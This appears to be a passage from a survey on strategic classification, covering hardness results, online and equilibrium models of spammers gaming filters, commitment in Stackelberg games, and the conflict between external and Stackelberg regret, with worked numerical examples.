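Without some such structure, the problem becomes intractable. Hardt and colleagues proved this for costs that behave like distances, meaning that they are the same in both directions and a detour never costs less than the direct route. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within 1/|X|^η of the strategic maximum, where |X| is the number of cases and η is any positive constant, even if Jury knows the true label of every case.

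The proof starts from a logic puzzle known to be NP-hard. Given a list of clauses with three statements each, the task is to choose one statement from each clause so that no two contradict each other. Hardt and colleagues turn any such puzzle into a population in which Jury can clearly beat a policy of rejecting everyone only if the puzzle has a solution. Any two different cases in this population are either 1.5 or 2.5 apart. Contestant will move any distance below 2, so cases 1.5 away are reachable and cases 2.5 away are not, which makes the hard instances effectively manipulation graphs. The theorem does not exclude an efficient method with a fixed error of, say, 1 per cent, because the precision it rules out becomes finer as the population grows.

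Jury could start with any rule and flip its prediction for one set of features at a time until no single flip helps. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that even finding such a stopping point is PLS-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as local-search problems that have no known efficient algorithm. Both hardness results concern computing time and place no limit on the accuracy of a learner with unlimited computing power.

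### Hidden features and hidden costs

Jury needs a cost function and a stock of unaltered examples, and a mail provider usually has neither. Dong and colleagues designed the first online version of strategic classification for a learner in that position. In each round the learner publishes the weights β of a linear classifier. A selector picks an agent, which means picking the true features x, the label and that agent's personal cost function d. The selector may choose badly for the learner but cannot react to the learner's earlier choices. If the message is spam, its sender reports the features z that maximise

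u(z) = β·z − d(x, z),

where β·z is the classifier's score for the message, with higher scores favouring delivery. Senders of wanted mail do not respond at all. The learner never sees x or d.

The reward in this formula is the score itself, so a spammer gains from a higher score even after the message is sure to get through, whereas the loan applicant stops raising the score at 650. Dong and colleagues replace the count of errors with either the hinge loss or the logistic loss.

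These choices let them look for conditions under which the learner's loss is a convex function of β. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so a learner that keeps stepping downhill will approach the lowest point. For wanted mail the loss is convex in the usual way, because nobody edits. For spam the loss rises with the score after editing, and it is convex if that score is itself a convex function of β. Dong and colleagues prove that this holds if the cost depends only on the change w = z − x and meets three conditions:

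- Every change other than no change at all has a positive cost.
- The cost is a convex function of the change.
- Multiplying the change by α multiplies the cost by α^r, for some fixed r greater than 1.

Half the squared length of the change, ½‖w‖², meets all three conditions. The spammer then maximises β·w − ½‖w‖², where β is the classifier's weight vector. The best edit is w = β, which raises the score of a message x to β·x + ‖β‖², a convex function of β. If the classifier has two weights, 0.3 and 0.4, every spammer raises the score by 0.25, regardless of the original message. Doubling both weights raises the gain to 1. Larger weights therefore lead to more manipulation, and the learner has to balance this against any accuracy they add.

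The condition on r matters because the reward has no upper limit. With r = 1, cost is proportional to distance, so each further step brings the same gain at the same cost, and a spammer would either never edit or keep editing forever. The theorem does not cover the loan applicant, who pays a flat $10 a point.

The learner still cannot compute which way is downhill after a spam message, because it doesn't know how the spammer would have responded to different weights. Dong and colleagues adapted a method by Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan that estimates the slope from a single observation:

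1. The learner adds a small random nudge to its current weights and publishes the result.
2. If the message was wanted, its features are genuine. The learner computes the slope of the loss directly.
3. If the message was spam, the learner knows only how large its loss was. It uses the direction of the nudge, multiplied by that loss, as an estimate of the slope. The multiplier also includes the number of features divided by the size of the nudge.
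4. The learner moves its weights a short way downhill, and back inside the permitted range if necessary.

A single estimate in step 3 is very noisy, but on average a nudge that led to a high loss pushes the weights away harder than one that led to a low loss. The average estimate equals the slope of a slightly smoothed version of the loss.

The guarantee is for Stackelberg regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed classifier when the spammers respond to that classifier. With n rounds and d features, expected regret is of order √n if no agent is strategic and √d · n^(3/4) if a constant share are. If the strategic share shrinks as n grows, the rate lies in between. With ten features and a million messages, and leaving out constants, the two rates give regret of about 1,000 and 100,000, or 0.001 and 0.1 per message. Setting the learner's step sizes requires knowing an upper limit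 on the share of strategic agents.

Dong and colleagues note that the regret of another algorithm, by Bubeck, Lee and Eldan, grows at a rate close to √n even when every agent is strategic, but it also grows with the number of features d as d^9.5. With ten features, and again ignoring constants, its regret bound would fall below that of the slower method after about 10³⁶ messages.

How much this helps in practice depends on whether a smooth loss is realistic. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, notes that in the settings that motivate the field, it is often infeasible to find a smooth loss once agents respond. For example, a loan applicant is either approved or rejected. Dong and colleagues left open how to handle agents with such all-or-nothing rewards. Chen and colleagues later studied these agents, using the number of classification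 errors as the learner's loss. They had to abandon the convex approach because this loss jumps when a small change in the weights puts the cut-off out of an agent's reach.

### The case for self-interest, and what it assumes

The case for modeling the manipulator as self-interested rests on what people want. Chen and colleagues write that students and spammers facing a classifier "merely want to game it for their own benefit". Hardt and colleagues object to zero-sum models because there are almost always cases in which both sides should do well, such as "a good student being admitted to a good college". In a zero-sum model, the college's gain would have to be the student's loss.

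A learner that accepts this account no longer has to guard against alterations that nobody would choose to make, and it can rely on qualified people to make the changes they need to be accepted. The qualified people bear the expense of those changes. The lender with a cut-off of 680 makes no errors, but every reliable applicant with a true score from 640 to 679 has to spend between $10 and $400 to get a loan that a lender with full information would have granted at once.

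This view also requires more knowledge than a manipulation set contains. In Hardt and colleagues' model, the learner must know the cost function itself. Dong and colleagues let costs vary between agents and remain hidden, but the costs must belong to a particular family and the reward must be the score. For manipulation graphs, Hutton and colleagues cite a 2023 impossibility result showing that if the learner does not know the graph, its number of mistakes may have to grow in proportion to the number of classifiers in H, rather than to the logarithm of that number as in ordinary online learning.

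Agents in these models also consider only the current prediction. Chen and colleagues call their agents myopic. This assumption fits someone who applies for one mortgage better than a spammer who sends mail every day and might accept some blocked messages now to mislead the filter later. The basic models also assume that agents calculate their best response correctly.

Self-interest restricts only the manipulator, and in the online models the selector is usually still worst-case. Dong and colleagues even let the selector set each spammer's cost of editing. A selector can keep sending the lender only applicants whom the current cut-off misjudges, even though each applicant is just trying to get a loan.

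The model also assumes that the agent knows the classifier. Hardt and colleagues defend this by arguing that secrets leak, that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions, and that regulation sometimes requires openness. The assumption fits a published credit cut-off well but is an approximation for spam, since Brückner and Scheffer themselves describe senders who rely on past experience and on experiments with the filter.

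## Equilibrium models and the question of who moves first

Email providers keep their filters secret, so a spammer usually writes a message without seeing the filter, and the provider trains the filter without seeing the message. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, model this as a game in which both sides move at the same time. They regard the leader-follower version as a pessimistic approximation, because it assumes the spammer has full information about the filter.

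The players and their choices are those of Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg game. The learner chooses the weights w of a linear filter, which blocks messages with a positive spam score, and a single player who stands for all senders turns each training message xᵢ into an altered version zᵢ. The training messages arrived at random, so the model has no worst-case selector. In the version called Nash logistic regression, each side minimises its own cost:

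- Learner: average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·zᵢ)) + (a/2)‖w‖²
- Sender: average of log(1 + exp(w·zᵢ)) + (b/2) × average of ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for wanted mail. The learner's first term falls when spam scores higher and wanted mail scores lower. The sender's first term falls when any message scores lower. The remaining terms penalise large weights and large edits. The learner and the sender therefore conflict over spam but agree that wanted mail should be delivered.

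Brückner and colleagues prove that this game has at least one Nash equilibrium if the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties are strongly convex, and both sides choose from bounded convex sets. A count of errors doesn't meet these conditions, so the costs above use a smooth substitute. Convexity also requires the model to let a sender insert a fraction of a word, although a real email either contains a word or doesn't. Brückner and colleagues expect this to make the filter somewhat too defensive, though less so than a worst-case filter.

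The theory also requires a unique equilibrium. Otherwise, the provider may play its part in one equilibrium while the senders play theirs in another, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. With the costs above, there is exactly one equilibrium whenever a × b is at least 1, so the easier it is to edit (the smaller b), the more the learner must hold down its weights to guarantee uniqueness. The general theorem also requires the two loss functions to have the same curvature, which Brückner and colleagues call "a crucial restriction". *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gave an earlier uniqueness theorem, but Kanzow found a flaw in its proof, which split a matrix into two parts, showed that both had a certain property, and assumed without justification that their sum had it too.

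In numerical tests, two algorithms always found the same equilibrium when a × b met the bound or fell short of it by a factor of up to four. With larger shortfalls, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

### Equilibrium filters on real mail

Brückner and colleagues trained their filters on 200 spam and 200 wanted messages at a time, drawn from four collections of 75,000 to 170,000 emails each. They scored each filter by its F-measure, the combined score Brückner and Scheffer used, which is 1 for a perfect filter. In one test, they compared an ordinary logistic regression filter with the equilibrium filter, both on unaltered mail and on mail that simulated senders had altered as the equilibrium predicts.

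| Mail | Ordinary filter | Equilibrium filter |
|---|---|---|
| Email provider, unaltered | 0.957 | 0.924 |
| Email provider, altered | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists, unaltered | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Mailing lists, altered | 0.958 | 0.976 |

On the provider's mail, the equilibrium filter lost 0.033 when nobody edited and gained 0.013 when senders did. It would produce a net gain on average only if senders edited in this way more than about 70 per cent of the time. On the mailing lists, the threshold is about 14 per cent. Brückner and colleagues say they cannot be certain that real spammers play an equilibrium.

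A second test used no simulated senders and, like the Stackelberg tests, compared the filters on later mail, 80 times. An equilibrium version of the support vector machine did significantly better than the ordinary one in 65 comparisons and significantly worse in 2. Against a filter built to withstand the worst deletion of 25 words, it won 57 and lost 3. That worst-case filter won 20 comparisons against the ordinary support vector machine and lost 30.

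These results favour modelling the sender as having its own aims rather than as wanting to cause errors, but the models also differ in the edits they allow. The worst-case filter was designed only for deletions, while the senders in the equilibrium models also added words, about 18 to each spam message in the provider's mail. Some of the advantage may therefore come from anticipating the right kind of edit rather than from modelling the sender's motive.

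The equilibrium filters took up to 150 times as long to train, and their advantage shrank as the training set grew. A provider would also find it hard to estimate the editing cost b from the mail it already has, because b had almost no effect on performance on recent mail held back for tuning but a much larger effect on later mail.

### A game small enough to solve by hand

In Brückner and colleagues' game, neither side needs to randomise, because smooth costs let each side adjust its choice gradually. With all-or-nothing choices, an equilibrium may exist only if both sides randomise. Suppose a provider chooses between a lenient and a strict filter, and a spammer chooses between plain and disguised spam. Each cell gives the provider's loss, then the spammer's payoff.

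| | Plain spam | Disguised spam |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | 0, 0 | 30, 2 |
| Strict filter | 10, 0 | 10, −1 |

The strict filter stops all spam but blocks some wanted mail, so the learner loses 10 whatever the spammer does. The lenient filter stops plain spam with no loss to the learner but misses disguised spam. The spammer loses 1 by disguising a message and gains 3 if it is delivered.

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the filter is lenient, the spammer does better with a disguise. If the spam is disguised, the provider does better with the strict filter. If the filter is strict, the spammer does better without the disguise, and if the spam is plain, the provider does better with the lenient filter.

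To find the equilibrium in random choices, let p be the probability that the learner uses the lenient filter and q the probability that the spammer uses a disguise. A disguise earns the spammer 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, and plain spam earns 0, so the spammer is willing to randomize only if p = 1/3. The learner's expected loss is 30q with the lenient filter and 10 with the strict one, so the learner is willing to randomize only if q = 1/3. In this equilibrium, the learner's expected loss is 10 and the spammer's expected payoff is 0.

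The learner can guarantee the same loss without considering the spammer's motives. Its expected loss is 10(1 − p) against plain spam and 10 + 20p against disguised spam. The larger of the two is lowest at p = 0, so the minimax strategy is to always use the strict filter, with a loss of 10. Committing publicly to a single filter does not reduce this loss, because the spammer responds to a lenient filter with disguised spam, giving the learner a loss of 30, and to a strict filter with plain spam, giving it a loss of 10.

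The learner does better if it can commit to a probability. Suppose it announces that it will use the lenient filter with probability just under 1/3, choosing independently for each message. The spammer's expected payoff from a disguise is then slightly negative, so a self-interested spammer sends plain spam every time. The learner loses 10 in the two-thirds of cases when the filter is strict and nothing otherwise, or about 6.7 on average. The filter's probabilities are almost the same as in the equilibrium, but the learner loses less because the spammer no longer disguises a third of the messages.

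If the spammer only wants to do harm, then with the same announcement the learner loses 30 in a third of cases and 10 in the rest, an average of about 16.7. The announcement therefore beats the strict filter only if less than a third of the spam comes from such spammers.

The spammer must also know the probabilities but not which filter was drawn. A self-interested spammer who knew the draw would disguise the message whenever the filter was lenient, and the loss would again be about 16.7. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, distinguishes more generally between committing to a mixture and randomly choosing which action to commit to, because in the second case the follower sees the result before moving.

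### What commitment is worth, and how fragile it is

A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy can always do at least as well as in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, as long as the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Conitzer argues that the leader can always announce its own equilibrium strategy, and every action that the follower uses in that equilibrium is still a best response. von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, extend the comparison to cases where ties go either way. Committing to a single action gives no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who commits to rock loses to an opponent who responds with paper.

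The gain from commitment disappears in zero-sum games, where the best announced mixture, the minimax strategy and the equilibrium strategy coincide. In the filter game, commitment helps because a failed disguise lowers the spammer's payoff by 1 without changing the learner's loss, so the learner can use that penalty as a deterrent. A spammer who wants only to do harm ignores the penalty, and the learner's best choice is then the strict filter.

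Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, show that the tie at the best mixture is a general problem. In games with finitely many actions, if the payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader's best commitment is either a single action or an unstable mixture, meaning one where the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. In the filter game, the best mixture is exactly 1/3, where the spammer is indifferent and the learner's loss could be 6.7 or 16.7, depending on the spammer's choice.

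Setting the probability p slightly below 1/3 breaks the tie, but a spammer who misjudges p may still disguise the message. Suppose the learner uses p = 0.33, and spammers each estimate p from 100 test messages. About 46 per cent of them will estimate a value above 1/3 and disguise their messages, which raises the learner's average loss to about 11, worse than the strict filter. With p = 0.25, only about 3 per cent will make that mistake, and the loss is about 7.7. The learner gives up roughly one point of the best possible gain to leave a wide margin for spammers' estimation errors.

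### A game in which the order does not matter to the learner

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) studies a game where the attacker's gain or loss from an attack is the reverse of the learner's. A known share of cases are attacks, and the honest cases follow a fixed distribution. Attackers can choose any features. Each attacker belongs to one of several types with different payoffs, and the learner knows only how common each type is. An attacker of type i who chooses features v gains Uᵢ(v) if the attack gets through and loses Cᵢ(v) if the learner catches it. The learner also incurs a loss for every honest case it flags.

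The attacker cannot influence the loss from false alarms, so adding that loss to its payoff leaves its behaviour unchanged and makes the game zero-sum. The learner's equilibrium strategy is then a minimax strategy, and so is any mixed strategy it would announce as leader. Both sides have to randomise, because each benefits from being unpredictable.

Finding that strategy looks hopeless at first. Thirty yes-or-no features allow about a billion different cases, and the number of possible classifiers is 2 raised to that number. Roussillon and Loiseau shrink the problem by looking only at π(v), the probability that the learner flags features v. Suppose the learner wants attackers of type i to gain no more than Gᵢ. An attack with features v earns on average

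Uᵢ(v) − π(v) × (Uᵢ(v) + Cᵢ(v)),

which is at most Gᵢ if

π(v) ≥ (Uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ) / (Uᵢ(v) + Cᵢ(v)).

The learner should use the smallest flagging probability that satisfies this condition for every type, since flagging more often would only add false alarms. The learner then only has to choose one number Gᵢ for each type. To apply the rule, it can draw a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each case and flag the case if π(v) is at least that threshold.

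Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate this with 284,807 real card payments. They assume that a fraudster gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and nothing otherwise, so the probability of flagging a payment becomes 1 − G/amount, or zero if the amount is below G. With G = €70, the learner would flag a €700 payment nine times in ten and a €140 payment half the time, and would let every payment under €70 through. The trained rule flagged €700 payments with a probability of about 0.9 when blocking an honest payment cost 0.6 per cent of its amount, and about 0.1 when it cost 7.4 per cent.

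In the online version, the learner does not know how common attacks are or what honest cases look like. Each round it sets its flagging probabilities, and any attacker who arrives best-responds to them. Afterwards, the learner finds out whether the case was an attack and, if so, of what type. Roussillon and Loiseau have it adjust the numbers Gᵢ by small steps, and prove that its Stackelberg regret after T rounds is at most

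½W²√T + L²(√T − ½).

W is the distance between the lowest and highest values that the Gᵢ can take. L is the largest ratio of the cost of a false alarm to Uᵢ(v) + Cᵢ(v), or 1, whichever is greater. Neither depends directly on the number of possible cases. If the learner adjusted π(v) separately for every v, W² would be the number of possible cases, which is about a billion with thirty features, and the bound would be useless for any realistic T.

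Even the better bound is useful only with a lot of data. In the card example, if the largest payment counts as 1, W and L are both 1 and the regret after a million payments is at most about 1,500. The largest payment in the data was €25,691, so the bound allows an excess loss of up to €39 per payment. A learner that accepted every payment would lose only about €44 per payment, even if every fraudster took the largest amount. After 100 million payments, the bound falls below €4 per payment.

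### Speed decides who leads

Most models take the order of play as given. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that the order depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months and spammers adapt every week, the spammers best-respond to the filter and the learner leads. If the provider instead retrains every couple of hours, the filter adapts to each week's messages before the spammers change them. The spammers then do best to choose messages that lead the provider to train the filter most favourable to them, so they lead and the learner follows.

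Zrnic and colleagues cite a ride-sharing platform where the drivers moved first and the pricing algorithm reacted. Drivers occasionally logged off together, the algorithm detected a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers logged back on.

In their model, a fixed population of agents chooses a joint alteration, and no worst-case selector decides who arrives. The agents adapt at a fixed pace, and the learner chooses whether to update more slowly or more quickly than they do. If the learner updates more slowly, Dong and colleagues' random-nudge method still limits regret growth to T^(3/4), provided the agents have enough time to respond between updates and the learner's loss after their response is convex. If the learner updates more quickly and reaches its best response between the agents' moves, the average outcome approaches the equilibrium in which the agents lead, provided they learn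 to anticipate its reaction.

Both sides can prefer the agents to lead. Zrnic and colleagues show this first for linear regression, where the learner predicts a number such as a test score. Agents can shift their features by a distance of up to B to raise their predictions. If the learner leads, the agents shift by the full B, and the learner shrinks its weights in advance to allow for this. If the agents lead, they know that the more they shift, the less weight the learner will give the features. When the true weights have length 1, a shift of length m raises predictions by m/(1 + m²), which is greatest at m = 1. With B = 2, agents who lead therefore shift by 1 instead of 2 and raise their predictions by 0.5 instead of 0.4. The learner's loss, excluding unavoidable noise, falls from 0.4 to 0.25. When B is 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

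For logistic regression where only agents with a negative label alter their features, they prove a weaker result, that neither side does worse when the agents lead. In simulations with B = 2, both sides did strictly better with the agents leading when a tenth or half of the agents had positive labels. The order made no difference in the long run when nine-tenths had positive labels, or when B was 1.

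These results depend on the agents acting as a group. A single spammer among thousands has almost no effect on the next filter and gains by shifting further than the group would like. The drivers had to coordinate to move the price. Without coordination, a fast learner may face agents who respond to the current filter and ignore how their responses will affect the next one.

In the filter game, whether the learner prefers to lead or follow depends on what it can commit to. If spammers lead and disguise just under a third of their messages, the learner's best response is still the lenient filter. The learner then loses just under 10, and the spammers earn about 0.67 per message instead of nothing. A learner that can commit only to a single filter would lose 10 by leading, so it does slightly better by following, but one that can announce a mixture of filters would rather lead and lose 6.7.

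*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) replaces the single learner with a population of institutions. In its lending model, the faster the institutions re-adapt to their users, the more likely they are to end up in the outcome they like least. The paper suggests that its results may differ from those of Zrnic and colleagues because it has many decision-makers.

### Is commitment realistic?

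Conitzer sets two conditions for a Stackelberg game: the leader cannot go back on its commitment, and the follower sees that commitment before moving. Announcing a mixture of filters is not enough to meet the first condition. Once spammers respond to the announced mixture with plain spam, the provider can cut its loss from 6.7 to zero by always using the lenient filter, so spammers who expect this will not believe the announcement. A secret filter appears to fail the second condition, because spammers cannot see it before they move.

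Defenders of the leader-follower model can cite its use in practice. Bulinski and colleagues list deployed security systems based on Stackelberg games, including schedules for airport security, air marshals and US Coast Guard patrols. These systems keep the same random policy long enough for an attacker to observe it. A lender that publishes a credit cut-off and keeps it for a year also commits to a rule that applicants can observe. Zrnic and colleagues' argument extends this to secret filters, because a provider that rarely updates its filter has in effect committed to it, even without announcing it.

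For the simultaneous model, Brückner and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs in full, that both are rational, and that the equilibrium is unique. A sender who cannot see the filter needs to know the provider's costs to work out which filter the provider would choose, while a follower who can see the filter needs to know only its own costs. They accept that the right model depends on the application, and recommend the Stackelberg model if senders can learn about the filter before they act, and a repeated simultaneous game if the learner keeps retraining on incoming data.

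In some games, including Roussillon and Loiseau's, the learner does not need to know who moves first. Conitzer cites a similar result by Korzhyk and others for many security games, in which a defender allocates guards among targets. Under a mild assumption, every mixed strategy that is optimal for the defender to announce is also an equilibrium strategy, so the defender can use it without knowing whether the attacker has been watching.

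Zrnic and colleagues leave open what happens when agents can choose how quickly they update. If both sides want to lead, each has a reason to update more slowly than the other, which Zrnic and colleagues suggest could prevent any interaction at all. In the filter game, both sides want to lead when they can commit to mixed strategies. The provider loses 6.7 by leading and nearly 10 by following, while the spammers earn 0.67 by leading and nothing by following.

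## Two ways to measure regret, and why they conflict

Regret compares the learner's known errors with the errors the best fixed classifier would have made. An email provider that has used one spam filter for a month has that month's mail, but the senders wrote it with that filter in mind. To estimate how a different filter would have done, the provider has to assume something about what the senders would have written instead.

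Let hₜ be the classifier that the learner used in round t, and let rₜ(h) be the features that the agent in round t would report to classifier h. Let ℓ equal 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues define the two versions of regret as follows:

- External regret = Σₜ ℓ(hₜ, rₜ(hₜ)) − min over h of Σₜ ℓ(h, rₜ(hₜ))
- Stackelberg regret = Σₜ ℓ(hₜ, rₜ(hₜ)) − min over h of Σₜ ℓ(h, rₜ(h))

The two regrets differ only in the last term. External regret holds the agents' reports fixed, while Stackelberg regret lets them change with the classifier. If no agent edits their features, the two are equal.

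The provider can calculate external regret by running every candidate filter over its stored mail. It cannot calculate Stackelberg regret, which depends on true features that it never sees. Low Stackelberg regret also does not guarantee low external regret. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2020) prove this in *Grinding the Space*, an earlier version of the same work, contrary to the intuition that Stackelberg regret is a stricter version of external regret.

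### Four messages and two filters

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. They construct a setting with self-interested agents and prove that every sequence of classifiers with sublinear regret by one measure, external or Stackelberg, has linear regret by the other.

In this setting, a message has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the learner has two filters:

- h delivers a message if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.
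- h′ delivers a message if x₂ is at most 0.5x₁ + 0.25.

Senders want their messages delivered and can move the features by a distance of up to δ = 0.1. The selector draws one of four messages at random, with fixed probabilities, rather than choosing them adversarially. The reports below assume that each sender makes the smallest edit that gets the message through.

| Message | Share of mail | True features | Reported to h | Reported to h′ |
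|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, spam | 5% | (0.40, 0.50) | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.42, 0.46) |
| B, spam | 15% | (0.60, 0.60) | unchanged | (0.62, 0.56) |
| C, wanted | 5% | (0.80, 0.90) | unchanged | unchanged |
| D, wanted | 75% | (0.65, 0.30) | (0.675, 0.325) | unchanged |

When the provider uses h, message A gets in after an edit and B gets in unedited, so the filter errs on 20 per cent of the mail. D falls just short of the line but gets in after a small edit. When the provider uses h′, both kinds of spam get in after edits, and C is too far from the line for an edit to get it in, so the filter errs on 25 per cent.

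External regret also needs the error rate of each filter on mail that senders wrote for the other one.

| | Mail written for h | Mail written for h′ |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of h | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Error rate of h′ | 0.05 | 0.25 |

When senders write their mail for h, the filter h′ errs only on C, because the spammers have not made the edits that would get them past h′. When senders write for h′, the filter h errs on B and D, whose senders had no reason to make the edit that h requires.

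Suppose the learner uses h for a fraction f of the T rounds and h′ for the rest. Its expected number of errors is

(0.20f + 0.25(1 − f))T.

On the same reports, h′ would make (0.05f + 0.25(1 − f))T errors. The other filter, h, would make (0.20f + 0.90(1 − f))T, which is always more. The external benchmark is therefore h′, and

external regret = 0.15fT.

If senders had responded to a single fixed filter throughout, the better choice would have been h, with 0.20T errors, so

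Stackelberg regret = 0.05(1 − f)T.

External regret is sublinear only if f shrinks towards 0, and Stackelberg regret only if f grows towards 1. Over 10,000 messages, a learner that always uses h has an external regret of 1,500 and a Stackelberg regret of zero. One that always uses h′ has an external regret of zero and a Stackelberg regret of 500. One that uses each filter half the time has regrets of 750 and 250. For every f, external regret plus three times Stackelberg regret equals 0.15T. The published proof covers only sequences that use one filter almost all the time, but these formulas hold for every mixture. The order of the filters doesn't matter, because senders respond only to the current one.

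### Where retraining ends up

Suppose the provider starts with h and retrains every month on the latest mail. On the first month's mail, h misclassified 20 per cent of messages and h′ would have misclassified 5 per cent, so the provider switches to h′. If senders take a few days to notice, the error rate falls to 5 per cent for those days, then rises to 25 per cent once they adapt.

At the next retraining, h would have made errors on 90 per cent of the new mail, so a provider that judges filters by stored mail keeps h′ and never goes back to h. It would be better off going back, although h would make many errors for the first few days, until D's senders resumed their edits.

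In the terms of the previous section, h′ is an equilibrium and h is the better commitment. The learner makes five more errors per hundred messages with h′ than with h.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same distinction for any prediction that changes the data it is meant to predict, with strategic classification as a special case. It calls a model performatively stable if the model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if its loss on the data it produces is no higher than any other model's loss on the data that other model would produce. In the table of error rates, h′ is stable because it has the lowest figure in its own column, but h is optimal because its error rate on the data it produces is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for h′. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic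 Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) stresses that stable points are generally not optimal and optimal points are generally not stable.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that all stable and optimal models lie close together if the loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola) and the data change gradually as the model changes. This result does not apply to h and h′, because a count of errors is not strongly convex.

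The gap can also be large with a strongly convex loss if the data respond strongly enough. In *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, Kabra and Patel (2024) work out a case where the learner predicts a single number θ and the loss is half the squared error. Raising θ by 1 raises the average outcome by μ and the spread of outcomes by σ. Retraining settles at the lowest possible loss multiplied by 1 + σ²/(1 − μ)², a factor of 2 when μ and σ are both 0.5. If only the average moves (σ = 0), retraining finds the optimum.

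### When the two measures do not conflict

*Grinding the Space* identifies two families of games in which one kind of regret limits the other. In a purely adversarial game, an agent's response to a classifier hurts that classifier at least as much as the agent's response to any other classifier would. The Stackelberg benchmark is therefore at least as high as the external one, so Stackelberg regret is at most external regret. A learner with low external regret then also has low Stackelberg regret.

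In a purely cooperative game, the inequality runs the other way. Agents' responses to a classifier are the ones that suit it best, external regret is at most Stackelberg regret, and a learner with low Stackelberg regret is safe on both. (The paper's wording of these two consequences is the wrong way round, but its inequalities are right.)

The two filters are a mixture of these cases. Filter h has an error rate of 0.20 on mail written for h and 0.90 on mail written for h′, because D's senders cooperate with it. Filter h′ has an error rate of 0.25 on mail written for h′ and 0.05 on mail written for h, because the spammers evade it. External regret therefore makes h look worse than it is and h′ look better.

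Whether the learner should aim for low external regret depends on what the manipulator wants. If the manipulator wants errors, as in the worst-case models, the game is always purely adversarial, so the learner can safely aim for low external regret when it is achievable. Against self-interested senders, some of whom are honest, low external regret may mean that the learner has settled on the wrong classifier.

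### Policy regret

This problem was studied in online learning theory before it came up in strategic classification. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) considers an opponent who can choose each round's loss based on everything the learner has done so far. External regret then compares the learner's loss with what other actions would have incurred under the same loss functions, even though the opponent might have chosen different ones if the learner had taken those actions.

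They show that a learner can play badly and still have low external regret. Suppose the opponent responds to one particular action by making every action give a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that keeps choosing that action loses in nearly every round, but its external regret stays close to zero because every other action would have lost as much against the same recorded responses. Policy regret instead subtracts, from the learner's loss, the loss of playing the best fixed action from the start, with the opponent reacting to that action. Dong and colleagues brought Stackelberg regret to strategic classification and call it a form of policy regret.

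No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. To prove this, consider an action that the learner plays in round one with positive probability p. If the learner plays it, the opponent assigns a loss of 1 in every later round, and otherwise it assigns no loss. The learner's expected loss is about pT, while playing any other fixed action throughout would have given zero loss.

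If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, the learner can fix this by keeping each action for a batch of rounds and treating the average loss over the batch as one observation. Only the first m rounds of a batch still reflect the previous action. This turns an algorithm with external regret of order √T into one with policy regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the policy regret is 10,000, compared with an external regret of 1,000 for the original algorithm. A mail provider whose senders adapt slowly can do the same. If it runs h and then h′, each for long enough, and compares their actual error rates, it will find 20 per cent for h and 25 per cent for h′, and choose h.

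In the model of Chen and colleagues, senders respond at once and only to the current filter, so the learner needs no batches. It can use a bandit algorithm, which learns only from the loss of the action it took. EXP3, for example, picks actions at random and gradually favours those that have done well. Arora and colleagues cite a regret bound for it of √(7Tk ln k) with k actions. With two filters and 10,000 messages, that allows at most 312 more errors than always using h. With 1,000 filters the bound is about 22,000, more than the number of messages. The learner avoids being misled by its stored mail, but it ignores nearly everything in it.

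### Does the conflict depend on one contrived example?

The theorem proves only that a conflicting case exists, and the example behind it is artificial in that the learner has just two filters. If the learner could use any linear filter, it could deliver messages for which 4x₁ − x₂ is at least 2.5. Both kinds of wanted mail have a true value of 2.3, and an edit of 0.1 can add up to 0.41, so both can get through. The spam can reach only 2.21, so this filter makes no errors, and a learner that always used it would have no regret of either kind. The same holds whenever some available classifier makes no errors against agents who respond to it, so the conflict can arise only in the agnostic setting.

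More filters do not remove the conflict in general. Take the spam scores from the first section, in the version where only spammers edit and can lower a score by up to 2. Suppose that of every 100 messages, 20 wanted messages score 4 and 8 score 5, while 5 spam messages score 6 and another 5 score 7. The rest are wanted messages scoring below 4 and spam scoring above 7, including some at 8.

In every 100 messages, a filter that delivers everything scoring up to 5 makes 10 errors, all of them spam let in. A cut-off of 4 lets in 5 spam messages and blocks 8 wanted ones, for 13 errors, and every other cut-off also makes more than 10. A learner with low Stackelberg regret must therefore use 5 almost all the time. But the spam that gets in has all been edited to score exactly 5, so on the same mail a cut-off of 4 would have blocked it and made only 8 errors. So external regret grows by 2 for every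 100 messages, even though the learner could choose any cut-off.

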